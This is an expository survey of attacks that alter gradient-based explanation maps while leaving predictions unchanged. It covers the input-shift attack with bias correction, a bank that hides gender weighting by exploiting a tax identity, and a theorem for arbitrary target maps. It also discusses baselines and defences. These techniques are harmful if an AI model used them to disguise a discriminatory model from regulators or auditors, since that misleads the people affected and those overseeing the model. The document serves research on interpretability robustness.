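# Shift, Fairwashing and Fooling Attacks on Gradient-Based Explanations of Neural Networks

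## Gradient-based explanations and what counts as fooling one

A neural network that classifies images turns many thousands of pixel values into one number per class and picks the class with the highest number. Gradient-based explanations are a family of methods for finding out which pixels mattered, since a person can't see this from the result. They use the network's derivatives, or a backward pass through its layers similar to calculating derivatives, to produce an explanation map. This map gives each pixel, or each feature if the input is something like a table row, a number that represents how much it mattered to the prediction. Researchers also call it a saliency map or a heatmap, and software usually draws it as a coloured picture.

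Between 2017 and 2020, several research groups showed that an attacker can change these maps, sometimes into a picture of the attacker's choice, while the network's predictions stay almost the same.

Most of the methods explain a score, which is the network's output for one class before the final softmax converts all the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues describe this as a convention in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020). It is sensible because the probability for "dog" after the softmax also depends on the scores for every other class.

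### Who relies on the maps

Doctors are the standard example of people who use these explanations. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, imagine a network that labels a pathology image as malignant. The doctor wants to know which part of the image led to the label, and may examine or biopsy that part. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, hope that a map will help a doctor learn a model's weaknesses and compensate for them. They also expect developers to use maps for debugging.

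*Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (Heo, Joo and Moon, 2019) describes a regulator who must approve a model that predicts people's incomes. The regulator can easily check accuracy by running the model on data it has not seen. Fairness is harder to check, and the regulator does so by looking at whether the explanations put weight on race or sex. *You Shouldn't Trust Me* (Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues, 2020) describes this sort of check as a common suggestion and warns organisations and regulators against relying on it. A bank might likewise show a rejected applicant an explanation map in which only financial features matter.

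Viering, Wang and colleagues (2019) point out in *How to Manipulate CNNs to Make Them Lie* that another system, rather than a person, could use the map to locate objects, such as pedestrians in front of a self-driving car.

None of these users can check the map against a correct answer, because they would first need to know how the network reached its decision, which is what they are using the map to find out.

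### The methods

Here $f(x)$ is the score at an input $x$ with features $x_1, \dots, x_d$, and $h_i(x)$ is the map's value at feature $i$. The running example is a small model with score $2x_1 + x_2$ at the input (1, 0), where the score equals 2.

The gradient explanation is the derivative of the score with respect to each feature:

$$h_i(x) = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

It measures how fast the score changes when one feature moves slightly and the others stay put. In the example it is (2, 1).

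Gradient times input multiplies this, feature by feature, by the input itself:

$$h_i(x) = x_i \, \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

For a linear model like this one, gradient times input gives each feature's exact contribution to the score, which is (2, 0) in the example. The two maps differ on $x_2$, but both are correct. The gradient is positive because raising $x_2$ would raise the score, while gradient times input is zero because $x_2$ is currently zero and adds nothing. Any feature with the value zero gets zero importance under gradient times input, so the map depends on which colour the image format stores as zero.

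Both methods can miss a feature that plainly mattered. Sundararajan and colleagues use a one-feature network built from a ReLU, the common network component that passes positive numbers on and replaces negative ones with zero. Its output is $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although the feature is the only reason that the output is 1. Their remedy is integrated gradients (IG), which averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the input and multiplies by the difference between the two:

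$$h_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + t\,(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, dt$$

The baseline is a reference input that represents the absence of the features, often an all-black image. In the flat example with baseline 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the average is ½. Multiplying by 2 gives an importance of 1. The values of an IG map always add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, software approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points.

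IG's weakness is that its attributions depend on the choice of baseline. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) use the model $x_1 x_2$ at the input (1, 1) as an example. IG gives (½, ½) with baseline (0, 0) but (0, 1) with baseline (1, 0), even though the model and prediction are the same.

Guided backpropagation changes the backward pass. An ordinary gradient calculation works from the output back to the input, and at each ReLU it lets the incoming gradient $\delta$ through only if the ReLU's own input $z$ was positive. Guided backpropagation also discards negative gradients:

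$$\delta_{\text{new}} = \max(0, \delta) \ \text{ if } z > 0, \qquad \delta_{\text{new}} = 0 \ \text{ otherwise}$$

The resulting map keeps only paths along which a neuron raises the score. These maps tend to be crisp, but they are not necessarily informative. Sarpong and Commey report an earlier finding that replacing a network's weights with random numbers leaves the maps looking much the same.

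Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the score at the output and hands it back layer by layer, dividing each neuron's share among the neurons that fed it. In the basic rule, neuron $i$ with activation $a_i$ and weight $w_{ij}$ to neuron $j$ receives

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k a_k w_{kj}}\, R_j$$

so that each contributor gets relevance in proportion to what it put in. The example gives (2, 0), the same as gradient times input. This is no accident, because the two methods coincide on ReLU networks without bias terms (the constants that a neuron adds to its weighted sum). But "LRP" covers several rules. The ε-rule adds a small constant to the denominator so that it cannot come too close to zero. The z⁺-rule uses positive weights only; Anders and colleagues use it for their experiments, with a separate rule for the first layer, and switch to the ε-rule for their proofs.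 Heo and colleagues use yet another mixture. A result about "LRP" in one paper is therefore not automatically a result about "LRP" in the next.

PatternAttribution comes from a complaint about all of the above. Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, construct data in which the first feature is a quantity $y$ plus noise and the second feature is the same noise alone. The best linear model for recovering $y$ subtracts the second feature from the first, so its weights, and its gradient, are (1, −1). The second feature looks exactly as important as the first, yet it carries no information about $y$ and serves only to cancel the noise. Their method learns from data, for each neuron, a pattern $p$: the direction in which the neuron's inputs vary together with its output $y$. For a linear neuron with weights $w$,

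$$p = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(x, y)}{w^{T}\,\mathrm{cov}(x, y)}$$

The backward pass then runs as usual, except that $w_i p_i$ replaces each weight $w_i$. In the noise example, the pattern is (1, 0), so all of the importance goes to the first feature.

Grad-CAM applies to convolutional networks, the usual architecture for images in these studies. Such a network slides small filters across the image, and each filter yields a feature map, a coarse grid showing where the filter responded. Grad-CAM takes the feature maps $A^k$ of the last convolutional layer and weights each by its average gradient:

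$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big), \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

where $N$ is the number of cells in the grid. A filter whose response strongly raises the score counts for more, and the outer ReLU removes negative values. The result is blurry. For VGG-16, a network that many of these studies use, Viering and colleagues work with a grid of 14 by 14 cells.

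SmoothGrad, finally, is a wrapper around any other method. It adds random noise $\epsilon_n$ to the input, computes the map, and averages over $N$ such copies:

$$h^{\text{SG}}(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} h(x + \epsilon_n)$$

Averaging removes much of the speckle in a gradient map, at the price of 10 to 50 backward passes where one would otherwise do.

| Method | Map for 2x₁ + x₂ at (1, 0) | What the user has to settle first |
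|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (2, 1) | only the class |
| Gradient times input | (2, 0) | the encoding, which decides what zero means |
| Integrated gradients | (2, 0) with an all-zero baseline | the baseline |
| Guided backpropagation | (2, 1) | only the class |
| LRP | (2, 0) | the rule for each layer |
| PatternAttribution | (1.6, 0.4) if the features vary independently and equally in the data | the data for learning the patterns |
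| Grad-CAM | none, as the model has no convolutional layer | the layer |
| SmoothGrad of the gradient | (2, 1) | the amount of noise and the number of copies |

Even a model with two features and no hidden layers has three different explanation maps. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every method of this kind relies on assumptions, and that anyone who publishes a map should state them.

### When an attack succeeds

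Since honest methods disagree this much, an odd-looking map is no proof of an attack. The studies ask for two things together: the outputs stay nearly the same, and the explanation clearly changes. Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, put both into one notation. If the attacker replaces the input $x$ with $x'$, the conditions are

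$$f(x') \approx f(x) \quad \text{and} \quad h(x') \neq h(x)$$

If the attacker replaces the model, the same two conditions compare the old and new models on the same inputs.

The condition on outputs matters most because a map should change when the prediction does. The more the outputs change, the weaker a changed map is as evidence of fooling. The papers differ in how strict they make this condition. Ghorbani and colleagues require only that the predicted class stays the same, so the network may become much less confident in it. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, require approximately the same output for every class. Heo and colleagues allow a small loss of accuracy over a whole validation set, so individual predictions may change.

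"Clearly changed" also has two meanings. Some attacks only make the map differ from the original. Others aim for a target map, a specific picture that the attacker wants the method to produce. Targeted attacks are more alarming because a map that merely looks broken might put a careful reader on guard. A more modest goal is enough to hide discrimination. Dimanov and colleagues try only to sharply reduce one number, the importance of a feature such as gender.

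An attacker has three places to work.

The encoding of the input is the convention for representing a picture as numbers. For example, black may be 0 in one system and −1 in another. In *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) add the same constant image to every input and adjust the network's first layer to cancel the shift. They propose that an explanation should not change when a transformation of the input leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, a requirement they call input invariance.

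An attacker can also target a single input, leaving the model unchanged and altering one image by an amount too small to see. This change is called an input perturbation. It resembles the better-known adversarial example, where a tiny change makes a network misclassify an image, but here the predicted class must stay the same. To compute the change, the attacker in these studies needs access to the network's weights.

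The last kind of attack, model manipulation, changes the model's weights or structure and leaves the inputs as they are. The obvious attacker is the model's owner, who has both the access and a motive. Viering and colleagues point out that outsiders could also do it, because many firms pay a cloud provider to train their networks or start from a model that a stranger has published. Heo and colleagues note that a regulator would struggle to notice the manipulation because the owner typically discloses neither the original model nor the training data.

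Baniecki and Biecek also list combinations, such as a backdoor, where a manipulated model behaves normally until a certain pattern appears in the input.

### Measuring how far a map has moved

Judging by eye whether two maps are "clearly" different is impractical for thousands of images, so the studies use a few similarity measures.

Mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared difference between corresponding pixels of two maps, and it is 0 when the maps are identical. Its size depends on the scale of the pixel values. Dombrowski and colleagues rescale each map so that its values add up to 1. For images of 224 by 224 pixels, the usual size for VGG-16, the MSE between two such maps cannot exceed about 0.00004. A small MSE is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the typical MSE between unrelated maps.

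The Pearson correlation coefficient measures how closely the values in one map follow a straight-line relation to those in the other. It runs from −1 to 1, with 1 for a perfect match up to scale (Dombrowski and colleagues, and Anders and colleagues, give its range as 0 to 1). Spearman's rank correlation applies the same calculation to the pixels' ranks instead of their values, so it measures how closely the two maps agree on the pixels' order of importance. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the maps patch by patch for brightness, contrast and local pattern, and comes closer to what a viewer would notice. It also equals 1 for identical maps.

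Top-k overlap is the share of the k most important features that are still among the top k after the attack. It suits readers who look only at the bright spots, and it can differ greatly from rank correlation. Suppose an attack on a 224-by-224 map moves the 1,000 most important pixels to the bottom of the ranking and does not change the order of the rest. The top-1,000 overlap drops to zero, but Spearman's correlation is still about 0.88 because the other 49,176 pixels have kept their order.

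Which maps are compared also determines whether high or low similarity counts as success. Ghorbani and colleagues compare the maps from before and after the attack, so they count low similarity as success. Dombrowski and colleagues compare the manipulated map with the target, so they count high similarity as success.

### The order of the papers, and the word "fairwashing"

The first two papers date from 2017. Ghorbani et al. perturbed single images, and Kindermans et al. shifted the input encoding. In 2019, Heo et al. and Viering et al. manipulated the model instead, while Dombrowski et al. perturbed single images so that their explanations matched a target map. In 2020, Dimanov et al. and Anders et al. also manipulated models, both with fairness in mind.

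The term for that last concern comes from *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, January 2019), which defined the word as "promoting the false perception that a machine learning model respects some ethical values". The paper is about surrogate models, not gradients. When a model is too complicated to read, a company can publish a simple one that imitates it, here a short list of if-then rules, and present that as the explanation. Many different rule lists imitate the same model about equally well, and some look much fairer than the original. Aïvodji and colleagues built an algorithm, LaundryML, to search for these. It scores each list on how often it disagrees with the original model, how unequally it treats two groups, and how long it is. The company then picks whichever list suits it. They see a legal loophole because European data protection law has a provision requiring explanations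 but does not specify what makes one valid.

Anders and colleagues extended the term "fairwashing" to gradient-based explanations. With LaundryML, the company keeps its unfair model and looks for a flattering explanation of it, whereas in their version the bank keeps the explanation method and alters the model until the method produces a flattering map. An auditor could prevent the surrogate trick by requiring a particular explanation method, but that would not stop the bank from altering its model.

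## Exact construction: shifting the input while the predictions stay the same

The owner of a neural network may be able to change its explanation maps without retraining it or changing its predictions. In the simplest method, which Kindermans and colleagues presented at a workshop of the machine-learning conference NIPS in 2017, the owner adds a constant shift to the inputs and adjusts the first layer to cancel it. A few lines of algebra prove that the predictions stay exactly the same.

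### Cancelling the shift

A first-layer neuron with weights $w$ and bias $b$ computes $z = w^T x + b$. Now add a vector $m$ to every input in the data. The vector has to be the same for every input, but its entries can differ from pixel to pixel, so $m$ may itself be a picture. Left alone, the neuron's sum would change by $w^T m$. The attacker therefore replaces $b$ with $b - w^T m$:

$$w^T(x + m) + (b - w^T m) = w^T x + b = z$$

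Each neuron has its own weights, so each gets its own correction. The first layer then passes on the same values as before, which means that every later activation matches too, and so does every score. The gradient also stays the same. The weights have not changed, and the same ReLUs are on for each pair of corresponding inputs, so the backward pass has nothing new to work with. Writing $f_1$ for the original network and $f_2$ for the altered one,

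$$f_2(x + m) = f_1(x), \qquad \nabla f_2(x + m) = \nabla f_1(x)$$

Take the model $2x_1 + x_2$ at the input (1, 0), and let $m = (-1, -1)$. Since $w^T m = -3$, the bias goes from 0 to 3. The input becomes (0, −1) and the score is $2 \cdot 0 - 1 + 3 = 2$, as before. The gradient is still (2, 1), but gradient times input changes from (2, 0) to (0, −1), which moves all of the importance from the first feature to the second.

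Shifting the input by $m$ adds $m \odot \nabla f$ to a gradient-times-input map, where $\odot$ means multiplication feature by feature. The attacker chooses $m$ and so has a lot of control over what appears in the map.

The integrated gradients map with an all-zero baseline also changes from (2, 0) to (0, −1). If the user also shifts the baseline by $m$, to (−1, −1), the differences between input and baseline are 1 and 0 again, and the map returns to (2, 0).

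### The test on handwritten digits

Kindermans and colleagues ran the test on MNIST, a standard collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. They trained a fully connected network with three layers of 1,024 ReLU units for 10 passes through the data, with black encoded as 0 and white as 1. The shift was −1 at every pixel, so black became −1 and white became 0. They built the second network from the first by correcting the biases, without retraining, and both have an accuracy of 98.3%. They then compared the two networks' heatmaps by eye, without computing a similarity score.

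Raw gradients, guided backpropagation and PatternNet each gave identical maps with and without the shift. PatternNet is a method related to PatternAttribution that sends the learned patterns backwards in place of the weights. None of the three methods multiplies anything by the pixel values, so changing the number that represents black does not affect their maps.

Gradient times input gave different maps before and after the shift. In the original encoding the background is 0, so only the pen strokes can receive importance. After the shift, the white parts of the strokes are 0 and receive none, while the background is −1, so each background pixel receives the negative of its gradient.

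The shift changed the IG maps when the baseline was all zeros but not when it was a black image. Kindermans and colleagues define "black" as the smallest pixel value in the dataset and compute this value after the shift, so their black baseline moves from 0 to −1 with the data.

"The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods" treats LRP as a special case of Deep Taylor Decomposition, which propagates relevance backwards relative to a reference point at each neuron. LRP sets that point to zero, and its maps changed when the input was shifted. PatternAttribution fits the same scheme but takes its reference point from the data. Its maps stayed the same because its patterns are computed from covariances, which do not change when a constant is added to a variable.

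SmoothGrad inherited the stability or instability of the method it was applied to. It was stable with guided backpropagation, PatternAttribution and IG with a black baseline, and unstable with gradient times input, LRP and IG with a zero baseline. With gradient times input, the instability persists because SmoothGrad adds its noise to the shifted input, so the error in each noisy copy of the map is $m$ times that copy's gradient. The noise averages to zero over many copies, but $m$ does not, because it is the same in every copy.

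Kindermans and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM. The shift cannot affect it, because Grad-CAM uses only the last convolutional layer, which the shift leaves unchanged. Viering and colleagues had to cancel a constant deeper inside the network to manipulate Grad-CAM.

### A checkerboard and a cat

The first shift did not affect IG with a black baseline because it was the same at every pixel. Kindermans and colleagues next set $m$ to a checkerboard image. Black then has one value on the light squares and another on the dark ones, so a baseline filled with the smallest value in the dataset is right on some squares and wrong on the rest, and the checkerboard shows up in the map. It appeared for gradient times input, LRP and both IG baselines. PatternAttribution was again unaffected.

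The two-feature model can reproduce this. In the table, $m = (0, -1)$ shifts the second feature and leaves the first unchanged, just as the board shifts only one of two neighbouring squares. Both features range from 0 to 1 in the original data.

| Method | Original map | After m = (−1, −1) | After m = (0, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Gradient times input | (2, 0) | (0, −1) | (2, −1) |
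| IG, all-zero baseline | (2, 0) | (0, −1) | (2, −1) |
| IG, smallest value in the data | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | (4, 0) |
| IG, zero baseline moved by m | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| LRP, basic rule without the bias | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (4, −2) |
| PatternAttribution, independent and equally varying features | (1.6, 0.4) | (1.6, 0.4) | (1.6, 0.4) |

The last experiment aims for a picture of the attacker's choice. Suppose the attacker wants gradient times input to produce a target map $\hat{s}$ for one particular image $x$. The shifted map is $(x + m) \odot \nabla f_1(x)$. Setting this equal to $\hat{s}$ and solving for $m$ gives

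$$m = \frac{\hat{s}}{\nabla f_1(x)} - x$$

with the division done pixel by pixel. In the small model, a target of (0, 3) requires $m = (0/2 - 1,\ 3/1 - 0) = (-1, 3)$. The bias becomes −1, the input becomes (0, 3), the score is still 2, and the map is (0, 3) as ordered.

Kindermans and colleagues used a hand-drawn cat as the target. The formula gives enormous shifts wherever the gradient is close to zero, so they limited each entry of $m$ to between −0.3 and 0.3, on a scale where black and white are 1 apart. With this limit, the digit remained visible in the shifted image and the map showed the cat only approximately. They write that the map would have shown nothing but the cat without the limit. They had solved for $m$ only for gradient times input, but the cat was also visible in the maps of LRP and of IG with either baseline. It was not visible in the PatternAttribution maps.

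This attack is targeted but not stealthy. A shift of 0.3 is nearly a third of the range from black to white, and the cat appears in the input as well as in the map. Kindermans and colleagues concede that a person looking at the images would notice the attack.

### Is the method at fault, or the baseline?

The paper concludes that methods such as IG with a zero baseline attribute incorrectly. The obvious reply is that the user shifted the data but forgot to shift the baseline.

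For IG the reply has a proof behind it. Since $f_2(u) = f_1(u - m)$, the line from $x' + m$ to $x + m$ in the new network passes through exactly the same gradients as the line from $x'$ to $x$ in the old one, and the two lines have the same length in every direction. Hence

$$\mathrm{IG}_{f_2}(x + m;\ x' + m) = \mathrm{IG}_{f_1}(x;\ x')$$

for any $m$, whether it is uniform, checkered or a cat. The result is older than the attack. Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, proved it for a family of cost-sharing rules that includes the one on which IG is based. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, list it among the desirable properties of an explanation method under the name affine scale invariance. Their illustration is a model that takes temperature as a feature: the feature's importance should be the same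 in Celsius and in Fahrenheit. The definition transforms the function, the input and the baseline together. Someone who converts the day's temperature to Fahrenheit and leaves the reference temperature in Celsius will get nonsense, and few people would blame the subtraction.

The property also holds on real data. *Explainable Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2024) explains a predicted house price in New Taipei City from six features, first in their original units and then after normalisation. The input values change, but the IG attributions are identical. The baseline is the average house, normalised in the same way as the inputs.

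Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, makes the criticism directly. Tan repeated the MNIST test with a shift of 0.5 and argues that the comparison "lacks fairness" because the black baseline shifts with the data while the zero baseline does not. Moving the zero baseline by the same amount restored the original map. Tan also reports that this remedy fails for a cross-shaped shift, and concludes that a patterned shift produces an entirely new model. This conclusion contradicts the equation above, which holds for every pattern. Tan's explanation relies on the network's uncertainty about uniformly grey images, but after a patterned shift the matching images are no longer uniform, so the analysis misses them. The remedy may have failed because the biases never cancelled the cross. In a convolutional network, each filter has a single bias for the whole image, which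 is not enough to cancel a pattern.

After the shift by (−1, −1), an all-zero input corresponds to (1, 1) in the old encoding, which is an all-white image. Compared with white, the input (1, 0) has the same first feature and a second feature that is lower by 1, which lowers the score by one point. The "wrong" map (0, −1) describes this comparison correctly and misleads only a reader who thinks the comparison is with black.

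So the objection succeeds for IG, but I would not extend it to every method on the list. Gradient times input has no baseline that the user can change. Sarpong and Commey describe it as the crudest approximation of IG with a zero baseline, using one gradient where IG would average many. The zero is built into the formula, and most users don't know they are comparing their image with anything. The basic form of LRP has the same hidden zero baseline. The shift does expose a fault in these two methods, because their maps depend on a convention unrelated to what the network learned.

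For IG, Kindermans and colleagues also reply that a user can move the baseline by $m$ only if they know that there was a shift and what it was, which an attacker will not disclose. A user who follows the usual advice, suggested by Sundararajan and colleagues, and chooses a black image for pictures or a zero vector for text gets the checkerboard. Users can make the same mistake when there is no attacker, and it is much harder to notice in audio or language, where nobody can tell at a glance what an input containing "nothing" should look like.

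This is a fair point about recipes, but the user can choose a suitable baseline without knowing $m$, given some data in the new encoding. The average of the shifted data is the old average plus $m$, pixel by pixel, so a baseline equal to each pixel's average also shifts by $m$, whether $m$ is the checkerboard or the cat. Kindermans and colleagues make nearly the same point when they note that suitable normalisation before the explanation would have fixed many of the methods. They object that it handles only one transformation at a time and that the methods would still fail under others.

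Sarpong and Commey argue that baseline dependence is "not strictly speaking a failure", because different baselines answer different questions. They consider it a failure if researchers do not state their baseline or if they present the map as the only correct one. By this rule, the zero-baseline maps in the MNIST test are not failures, since the paper states the baseline. A heatmap in a bank's brochure would be a failure if the brochure did not mention the baseline.

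### What input invariance does and does not require

$f_1$ and $f_2$ are different functions, although Kindermans and colleagues describe the shift as a transformation that has no effect on the model. Given the input (1, 0), the original small model returns 2 and the altered one returns 5. They agree only when the altered model receives the shifted version of the original model's input, so the requirement is just that the data encoding and network together give the same predictions.

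Later papers have sometimes confused input invariance with a different property. *A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) accepts input invariance as clearly desirable, but illustrates it with an image whose contents move sideways, in which case the explanation should move too. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023) treat the two cases separately, for networks whose predictions do not change under some symmetry of the input. They call the property explanation invariance if the explanation should stay the same and explanation equivariance if it should move with the input, and they give a measure for each. They keep the network fixed, whereas the attack on MNIST has to change the biases.

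Passing the shift test is also weak evidence that a method withstands other changes of encoding. Suppose the first feature of the small model is measured in a unit ten times smaller, so that 1 becomes 10 and its weight falls from 2 to 0.2. The gradient changes from (2, 1) to (0.2, 1), which makes the second feature look five times as important as the first. Gradient times input stays at (2, 0). The raw gradient therefore withstands shifts but not changes of unit, and the reverse is true of gradient times input. IG withstands both if its baseline is converted in the same way as the input.

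A stable map can still be a poor explanation. A method that ignored the network altogether, for example, would satisfy input invariance perfectly. PatternAttribution's maps stayed stable under every shift, yet *When Explanations Lie*, by Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, reports that the method fails the same random-weights check as guided backpropagation. Of the methods they tested that modify the backward pass, only DeepLIFT passed. It compares each neuron's activation with a reference activation.

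### Choosing a baseline

In *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025) criticise Kindermans and colleagues for making the choice of baseline depend on the task without giving clear guidance on how to make it. They propose a baseline on the decision boundary, where a two-class network gives each class a probability of one half. It should also lie among realistic data and be the boundary point closest to the input. Their search starts from an example and steps towards randomly chosen examples of the opposite class, taking smaller steps as the probability approaches one half.

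A shift moves the data and the boundary together, so the nearest boundary point also moves by $m$ and the map stays the same. Changing a feature's unit, however, changes which boundary point is nearest. If the boundary of the small model is where the score equals 0, and realistic data extend that far, the closest point to (1, 0) is (0.2, −0.4) and the IG map is (1.6, 0.4). With the first feature in the smaller unit, the same procedure gives about (0.08, 1.92). Users would first have to agree on a scale for every feature. The experiments of Morasso and colleagues do not show whether this matters in practice, because they all use synthetic data, and the largest set has only 2,500 simulated brain images.

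Tan proposes a maximum-entropy baseline, the input for which the network's output is spread most evenly across the classes. On a fully connected MNIST network, it scored 0.321 on Tan's own test, against 0.272 for the zero baseline. But the test may favour it, because important pixels are replaced with values from the same maximum-entropy baseline. On a larger network for small colour photographs, Gaussian noise did slightly better.

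Averaging is the more common approach. *FRInGe* (2026) reviews several versions, including Expected Gradients, which averages IG over many baselines drawn from the data, and a particle-physics application that averages over background events. More recent proposals weight candidate baselines by suitability. Baselines drawn from the data move with any constant shift, so this particular attack no longer works.

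They are not always the best choice in other respects. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) compared four baselines for text. The mask token, a placeholder for a hidden word, performed best, with zero close behind and the mean among the worst. With images, a black baseline gives zero importance to every black pixel, because those pixels equal the baseline. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, give the example of a blackbird, whose black pixels get none even if the network recognised the bird by its colour.

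In some fields no neutral input exists. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) points out that a weather-like system has no obvious "null" state. A forecaster could reasonably compare today's weather with the average for the date, with a reference forecast, or with another run of the same model. Each comparison answers a different question, and invariance to shifts does not determine which one to use.

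### What the attacker has to control

The attacker must control the encoding of every input the network receives, including those the user wants explained, and must be able to edit the first-layer biases. They need the first-layer weights to calculate the bias corrections. To make the explanation show a chosen picture, they also need the gradient at one chosen image. The attack requires no training and very little computation. A model's owner or supplier could meet these requirements, but an outsider who can only submit an image could not.

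The attack also requires the user to apply a vulnerable method to the converted images that the attacker supplies. An auditor with access to the original images and the conversion code can avoid the attack by treating the conversion as part of the model. The combined function is $f_2(x + m)$, which equals $f_1(x)$, so the gradient, gradient times input and IG all return their original maps.

A patterned shift is easier to notice in a convolutional network. Each filter uses the same bias at every position in the image, so the attacker would have to add a separate bias for each position or an extra layer that subtracts $m$, and either would show up in the network's structure. A uniform shift needs only the ordinary biases, except at the edges, where many networks pad the image with zeros.

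One small network is enough to support the central claim, because the derivation concerns only the first layer and holds however many layers follow, and a single counterexample refutes the idea that a method always satisfies input invariance. It is poor evidence of how much damage the attack would do elsewhere. Kindermans and colleagues show colour photographs explained on VGG-16, but those pictures compare different reference points and involve no shift. They did not test audio or language models, which worry them most because a manipulated map would be hardest to spot there.

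## Exact construction and proof: models with the same outputs and different explanations

The shift attack requires control over how the inputs are encoded. A model's owner can also exploit regularities in the data without changing the encoding. Anders and colleagues illustrate this with a bank that discriminates against women and wants its explanation maps to highlight financial features instead of gender.

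### A bank that hides gender

The bank uses logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results to get a score, and converts the score into a probability with a sigmoid function. Gender is 1 for men and −1 for women. Income is divided by the highest income in the data, so it never exceeds 1. The weights are 0.9 for gender and 0.1 for income. A man therefore scores between 0.9 and 1, and a woman between −0.9 and −0.8. If the bank lends whenever the score is positive, gender alone determines who gets a loan. The gradient explanation of a logistic regression is its list of weights, so gender has 90% of the total weight in the explanation.

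The bank now adds a third feature, the tax that each applicant paid. Everyone in the example pays a flat 40%, so 0.4 × income − taxes equals zero for every applicant, and the bank can add any multiple of this zero to the score without changing a single decision. Anders and colleagues multiply it by 1,000:

$$(0.9,\ 0.1,\ 0) + 1000 \times (0,\ 0.4,\ -1) = (0.9,\ 400.1,\ -1000)$$

For a woman with an income of 0.5 who pays 0.2 in tax, the original model outputs −0.9 + 0.05 = −0.85, and the new one outputs −0.9 + 200.05 − 200 = −0.85. But gender's share of the gradient has fallen from 90% to 0.9/1401.0, or about 0.06%.

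The trick also fools gradient times input. For a linear model, LRP with the ε-rule and IG with an all-zero baseline give the same map as gradient times input, so the trick fools them too. Anders and colleagues first tried it on two real credit datasets, but the licences did not allow them to publish the results, so they generated artificial applicants instead. Using artificial applicants matters little because this model's gradient is the same for every applicant.

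Gender's weight is still 0.9, and it looks negligible only because Anders and colleagues rescale each map so that the absolute values add up to 1. A reader of the unscaled gradient-times-input map would see +200.05 for income and −200 for taxes, and might notice that the two nearly cancel. An auditor could also detect the effect of gender without a map, because changing only an applicant's gender moves the score by 1.8 in both models.

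The large weights have another cost. The two models agree only as long as the tax figure is exactly right. If it is off by 0.001, the new model's score moves by 1. With a top income of 20,000, that is a mistake of 20 on a tax return, and it would be enough to turn the woman's −0.85 into 0.15 and get her the loan. The bank can choose a smaller multiplier, but then gender becomes easier to see:

| Multiplier | Weights on gender, income, taxes | Gender's share of the gradient | Effect of a 0.001 tax error on the score |
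|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.9, 0.1, 0) | 90% | 0 |
| 10 | (0.9, 4.1, −10) | 6% | 0.01 |
| 100 | (0.9, 40.1, −100) | 0.6% | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | (0.9, 400.1, −1000) | 0.06% | 1 |

Anyone who inspects the weights will also wonder why a bank would reward income and penalize taxes so heavily. Anders and colleagues call the example oversimplified and use it to introduce a theorem about models and data of any shape.

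### The general theorem

Pixels in a photograph follow rules, as the tax column does in the credit example. An image made of random pixels would almost never look like a photograph. Researchers therefore often assume that real images lie on a data manifold, a surface with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. Call the number of inputs (pixels, for an image) $D$ and the dimension of the surface $d$. In the credit example $D$ is 3, and all applicants lie on a flat surface with $d = 2$, which leaves the bank one direction to exploit.

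Training and testing only ever involve points on the surface. They determine how the score changes along it, but not how the score changes when the input leaves it. The theorem of Anders and colleagues turns this into a construction. Near any point of the surface, describe an input by its position $u$ along the surface, which takes $d$ numbers, and by its distances $r_1, \dots, r_{D-d}$ from the surface in the remaining directions. Then define a new model

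$$\tilde{g}(u, r) = g(u) + \sum_{j=1}^{D-d} r_j\, v_j(u)$$

where $g$ is the original model restricted to the surface and the $v_j$ are functions of the attacker's choice. On the surface every $r_j$ is zero, so the two models give the same output. The derivative with respect to $r_j$, however, is $v_j$, which can be anything. This is the bank's trick again, with $r_j$ as the quantity that is always zero and $v_j$ as the multiplier.

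A curved surface usually needs several overlapping patches, each with its own coordinates. The proof builds a function on each patch and blends these functions with smooth weights that add up to 1 everywhere. On the surface, each function equals the model, so the blend does too. Because the weights' sum is constant, their derivatives cancel, and the gradient there keeps the chosen values.

The attacker now sets each $v_j$ to the corresponding value of the target map. The new map matches the target exactly in $D - d$ directions and may be wrong in the remaining $d$. Anders and colleagues rescale both maps so that all values lie between −0.5 and 0.5. No squared error can then exceed 1, which gives

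$$\mathrm{MSE}(h_{\tilde{g}}, h^t) \le \frac{d}{D}$$

where $h^t$ is the target map. For small grey images of 28 by 28 pixels, $D$ is 784, and Anders and colleagues estimate the surface with 30 dimensions. The bound is then 30/784, or about 0.04.

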